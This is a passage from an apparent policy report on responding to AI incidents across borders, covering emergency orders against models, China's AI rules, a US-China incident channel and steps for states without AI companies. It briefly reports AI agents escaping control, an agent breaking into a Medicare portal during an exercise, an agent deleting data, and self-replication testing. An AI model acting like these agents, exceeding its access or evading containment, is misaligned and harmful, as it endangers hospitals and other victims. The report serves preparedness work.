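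In June, Commerce would have had to give Anthropic written reasons with its order on Friday evening. Over the weekend, testers could have tried the alleged jailbreak on Fable and the same code on GPT-5.5. OpenAI could have provided access to its model but not advised on whether Fable should stay off. By 5:21 on Monday afternoon, the government would have had to persuade a judge or let the order lapse. If Anthropic's account was correct, its customers would have lost access for three days instead of 18. If the reports of unknown flaws and working attack code were correct, the government would have had evidence to show.

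When someone has demonstrated a weakness but nobody is known to be exploiting it, it may be even better for officials to go to a judge before issuing an order. CNA reports that Anthropic has offered lawmakers a draft bill that would require this. The law could allow an immediate order only when harm is under way or likely within hours, and officials would have to say which they were claiming.

The division would work badly if officials could avoid it. Commerce used export law in June because it was available and needed no judge, and could do so again unless Congress made the new procedure the only route for emergency orders against AI models. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, so a 72-hour limit might often become a formality. The audit would then matter more, because officials who expect it to expose a bad decision have some reason to check the facts first.

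Conflicts of interest would remain among the advisers. Most people who understand a frontier model work for its developer or a competitor, and excluding them all would leave the official with little expertise. Letting rivals supply test results would reduce the problem, because others can repeat a test. Anyone who reported a flaw in a competitor's model to the government would also have to send the evidence to the competitor, unless doing so might warn an attacker. In June, this requirement would have given Anthropic more than a verbal account of the allegation.

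Secrecy is harder to deal with. For a discovery like the encryption weakness, the advisers would have to be a small group, and both they and the auditor would need security clearance. Foreign governments might still not be told, since the NSA would be no more obliged to share than before. The auditor could at least set a date for reviewing whether the details still needed protection, which would partly address Soghoian's complaint about secrecy without publishing anything an attacker could use.

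A standing rota of advisers would also cost money in months when nothing happened. Safety institutes would need more staff, and companies would have to release engineers they would rather have building products. Hersman suggests a model based on military reserves, in which the government vets experts in advance and calls them up when it needs them. That would be cheaper than a full-time team, but the reservists would need regular exercises with the officials who would have to trust their advice in an emergency.

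## Can the network include China and states without AI companies?

An official can order a cloud provider to isolate a machine only if the provider is subject to the law of the official's country. Most frontier developers are American, and so are the three largest cloud providers and the main independent designers of AI chips. China has the second-largest group, which includes Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Most other countries have no such company, though an escaped agent can reach their hospitals just as easily. A network of only American firms would have nobody to call about an agent running on a Chinese company's servers, and most potential victims would live in countries with no company in the network.

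### What happened when FIRST suspended members

FIRST, the worldwide association of response teams, has included teams from rival countries for decades, but has suspended some of them. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List, which bars companies from sending a listed firm American technology without a licence. FIRST, a US non-profit, suspended Huawei that September, citing the export rules.

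Researchers could still report flaws directly to Huawei's product security team, but Huawei lost its place in a community that might have told it about flaws before they became public. Phone companies in many countries use its equipment, so their customers shared the risk.

In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. One was a team at the Russian security company Kaspersky that protects industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2022) reported that the suspension was temporary and objected that it called into question "the fundamental principle of trust".

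But keeping the Russian teams would have damaged trust too. A Ukrainian team could hardly use a mailing list that Russian teams read to describe a Russian attack, even if Kaspersky had done nothing wrong. It is unclear whether or when FIRST readmitted the suspended teams.

An AI network could keep its confidential warnings separate from its contact directory, so that a suspended team would stop receiving warnings but other members could still call its emergency number. Telling a Russian team that a server in Moscow is attacking a hospital, for example, would reveal very little. Before the next dispute, the network would have to adopt this rule and ask governments to confirm that such calls do not breach their sanctions.

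### China's response system

CNCERT, China's national response team, joined FIRST in 2002 and helped found APCERT, an association of response teams in Asia and the Pacific. A foreign team that traced an attack to a machine in China would normally start by contacting CNCERT.

CNCERT also helps write AI policy. With TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, it published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and updated it in September 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the Framework's list of risks includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. They also report that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same watch list as earthquakes and infectious diseases.

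| Chinese document | Status | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Register models that could sway public opinion, and pass a security assessment before release |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–25 | Guidance | Manage risks according to how and where people use the system, its scale and its intelligence |
| Basic Security Requirements, 2025 | Recommended standard | Test for 31 kinds of risk and have a way to respond quickly |
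| Emergency Response Guidelines, 2025 | Guidance | Sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, monitor what goes in and out of the model, and prepare a response |
| AI Safety Commitments, 2024, updated 2025 | Voluntary | Test models throughout their life and fix weaknesses promptly |

Companies can therefore ignore the documents written specifically for AI emergencies. Zhang and colleagues also find that Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and contain much less on preventing catastrophes.

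China's general rules on cyber incidents are stricter. Since November 2025 its internet regulator has required most companies that run networks to report serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. The EU gives AI developers two days. But the Chinese reports go to Chinese authorities, and a foreign hospital has no right to see them.

In early 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rapidly adopted an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw. CNCERT warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or essential business data. Central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance told users to monitor it and shut it down if it behaved abnormally. Zhang and colleagues see a parallel with emergency response. The episode shows that Chinese authorities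 can act together quickly at home, but restricting customers' use of a product is easier than tracing an agent through foreign networks.

#### What Chinese developers have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the first version of the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, and five more signed the update in July 2025. The update calls for signatories to assess how people might abuse their systems in "frontier fields". Three Chinese developers, MiniMax, 01.ai and Zhipu (now Z.ai), also signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, but none has published the safety framework it promised. This problem is not limited to Chinese companies, since eight of the twenty signatories worldwide had not published theirs.

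Outsiders know little about what the Chinese companies do in practice. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, found that three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, without publishing the results. A company that keeps its tests private can still answer an emergency call, but foreign responders would know little beforehand about what its models can do.

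If an agent uses a model hosted by a Chinese company, responders would want that company to cancel the agent's API key, as they would ask OpenAI to do. Alibaba also rents out servers in many countries and could isolate them. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and their makers could only offer advice about copies running on other people's machines.

Chinese companies are unlikely to join the Frontier Model Forum for this purpose, since its members have reportedly used it to look for Chinese firms copying their models. A separate emergency directory would require much less of both sides, because they wouldn't have to share research or weaknesses.

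### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency line for AI since 2023. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

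In May 2026 China's foreign ministry announced an AI dialogue with the United States "between the two governments" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials held the first session in September, during trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and another exchange by November. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in almost the same words, but with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

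US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

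Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always be involved in major military decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). It is unclear whether officials held the planned exchange around the summit, or whether the channel is working yet.

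#### When to use it

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

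OpenAI has reported no evidence that its agent reached individual patients' records in the Australian Medicare portal break-in, so a similar break-in at a Chinese agency would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo's lower threshold seems better for contacts between technical staff because it would give them regular practice, and because a minor break-in may be the only warning of a worse one. Political leaders need a higher threshold. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

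A clear threshold would also help each side interpret the other's silence. Without one, Chinese officials who discovered an American AI agent in a power company's network might assume that Washington had sent it and take the lack of a call as confirmation. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack, according to EconoTimes.

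#### The place of companies

The US and Chinese governments both describe a channel between states, and neither has announced a role for companies. Triolo noted that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. China has a four-hour reporting rule for cyber incidents, but it may not clearly cover an agent that escapes from a company and harms only foreigners. The United States has no federal equivalent, only state laws and voluntary guidance. US officials using the channel could therefore know less about American agents than the companies do.

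Suppose an AI agent using a Chinese developer's hosted model breaks into an Ohio hospital's computers on a Friday night. The hospital would call CISA, and CISA would call the US contact for the channel with Beijing. The US contact would alert a Chinese counterpart, who would find the right regulator, and the regulator would call the developer. Each step might take minutes if staff are on duty and hours if they aren't. Calling the developer directly would be faster, but its staff might refuse to act on a foreigner's request without official approval.

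The two governments could solve this by approving a short list of requests in advance. A hospital's responders could then send a Chinese developer a hash of the agent's access key and ask it to suspend the account, and both governments would receive a copy of the request. Without such a list, Chinese engineers may feel safe using only the slower route through Beijing.

### What engineers could lawfully tell each other

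American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, but they allow some sharing in emergencies. Since 2017, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate export controls, has exempted information from its controls on hacking technology when it is shared to disclose a software flaw or respond to a cyber incident. The United States has adopted this exemption, but it does not override the Entity List and was not written with dangerous AI models in mind.

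Since September 2021, Chinese rules have forbidden people to give details of an unpublished software flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. Makers must also report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days.

A few months later, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free logging program. The engineer reported it privately to the American foundation that maintains the program, which is standard practice in coordinated disclosure. But China's industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. Engineers who remember this are likely to notify the Chinese government before contacting anyone abroad.

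The table gives a rough idea of what lawyers on each side would probably allow during an emergency. The answers could change if the information were classified or identified individual customers.

| Information | American engineer to a Chinese company | Chinese engineer to an American company |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses and times of an attack | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, perhaps after asking a regulator |
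| An unpublished flaw in the other company's software | Usually allowed, but a company on the Entity List may need a licence | Allowed if the American company makes the software |
| An unpublished flaw in a third company's software | Possibly allowed for incident response | Forbidden unless the recipient makes the software |
| How a model got past its safeguards, with working attack code | Risky without a licence | Risky without official approval |
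| A model's weights | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

The first row covers most of what responders need to stop an agent, so strict secrecy laws need not prevent containment. They would hinder the later diagnosis more, when engineers want to compare how their safeguards failed.

Commerce added Z.ai to the Entity List in January 2025 under its old name, Zhipu. Hugging Face could download Z.ai's model and use it against OpenAI's agents, but an American engineer who found a dangerous weakness in that model might need a licence to explain it privately to Z.ai. Publishing the weakness would usually avoid the export rules, which do not cover published information, but would also reveal it to attackers. A standing exemption for reports of safety flaws would remove the incentive to publish too early.

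American companies may not be able to give Chinese defenders access to their models either. The June order against Anthropic treated use of a model over the internet as an export, and although the Commerce Department withdrew the order, companies' lawyers will still take it into account. CNCERT, China's national cyber response team, is unlikely to get the kind of access to American cyber models that Poland's response team has.

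### What states without AI companies can do

Suppose the hospital group in the earlier example is in Kenya. The agent's developer is American, and its rented machines are in a second country. The Kenyan authorities have no legal power over either company's staff, but they can still prepare in several ways.

#### Emergency contacts

Kenya's government can name a contact point for AI incidents and ask every large developer and cloud provider for an emergency number in return. This costs very little and would save hours when a victim needs to find the right company. But it does not make the company answer, or call first when its own agent is at fault, as the Medicare case showed.

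Companies could make these contacts more useful by promising to accept urgent calls from any national response team. A false alarm from a team in Nairobi would take up a few minutes of a duty engineer's time.

#### Terms in government contracts

A government that buys AI or cloud services can set conditions before it signs the contract. A health ministry could require that, if one of the supplier's AI agents enters a government system without permission, the supplier warn the ministry within 24 hours, preserve the logs and provide an engineer.

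The words "any of the supplier's agents" are needed because an ordinary contract covers only the service the government bought, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was part of an internal exercise at OpenAI. The terms bind only companies that want the government's business, and a private hospital would need its own contract. If a supplier breaks its promise, the government may later win compensation in court, but that will not help during the attack. Several small countries could negotiate together to get terms that a large company might refuse to any one of them.

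#### Conditions on selling in the country

The EU can require foreign developers to report to it because few of them want to lose European customers. Zhang and colleagues note that its Code of Practice also encourages early reports by not treating them as admissions of wrongdoing. Other countries could copy that rule at no cost.

A small country has less leverage, since a company might stop selling there. When an incident affects its people, it would do better to ask for a copy of any report the company already has to send to the EU or California. This would be little extra work for the company, though the report might arrive days after the attack. Rules tied to market access also don't cover developers that do no business in the country, or people who download an open-weight model. An escaped agent can break into a Kenyan hospital even if its developer is barred from selling in Kenya.

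#### Power over local machines

Many countries without a frontier developer have data centres, and all of them have internet providers. A law could let the national response team order a local data centre to isolate a machine for a day or two while a judge reviews the evidence. This is the only option here that lets a government stop part of an attack without a foreign company's help.

A state can cut off an AI agent only within its own borders. If an agent attacked a hospital in Kenya, the government could have the hospital's servers disconnected and ask internet providers to block the agent's known addresses, but the agent could keep running abroad and return from a new address. Officials would also need enough skill to tell an attack from ordinary traffic, and rules to stop them from using these powers against political opponents.

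#### Regional teams

A small response team may not be able to keep an engineer on duty every night, but ten countries could share one. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations opened a regional response team in Singapore in 2024. Similar teams could arrange access to cyber models for all their members, as Poland's national team has done for itself, and represent their members in talks with developers.

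APCERT's members include China's CNCERT and teams from Japan and Australia, both US allies, and it runs a joint exercise every year. If Washington and Beijing were not speaking, a member in a third country could still pass on a technical warning. But APCERT cannot give companies orders, and a government that distrusts another member may withhold what it knows.

#### AI safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the EU. China was not a member, but it has since set up the China AI Safety and Development Association to play a similar role abroad.

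Membership in the network lets Kenya ask institutes that test frontier models how a particular model behaves, which Kenya's response team could not easily find out elsewhere. The network mainly works on methods for testing models. It has no public on-call rota and no power to withdraw a model, and the American and British institutes may have promised developers to keep some test results secret. Kenya's officials could ask both institutes now what they would be free to share in an emergency and whom to call at night.
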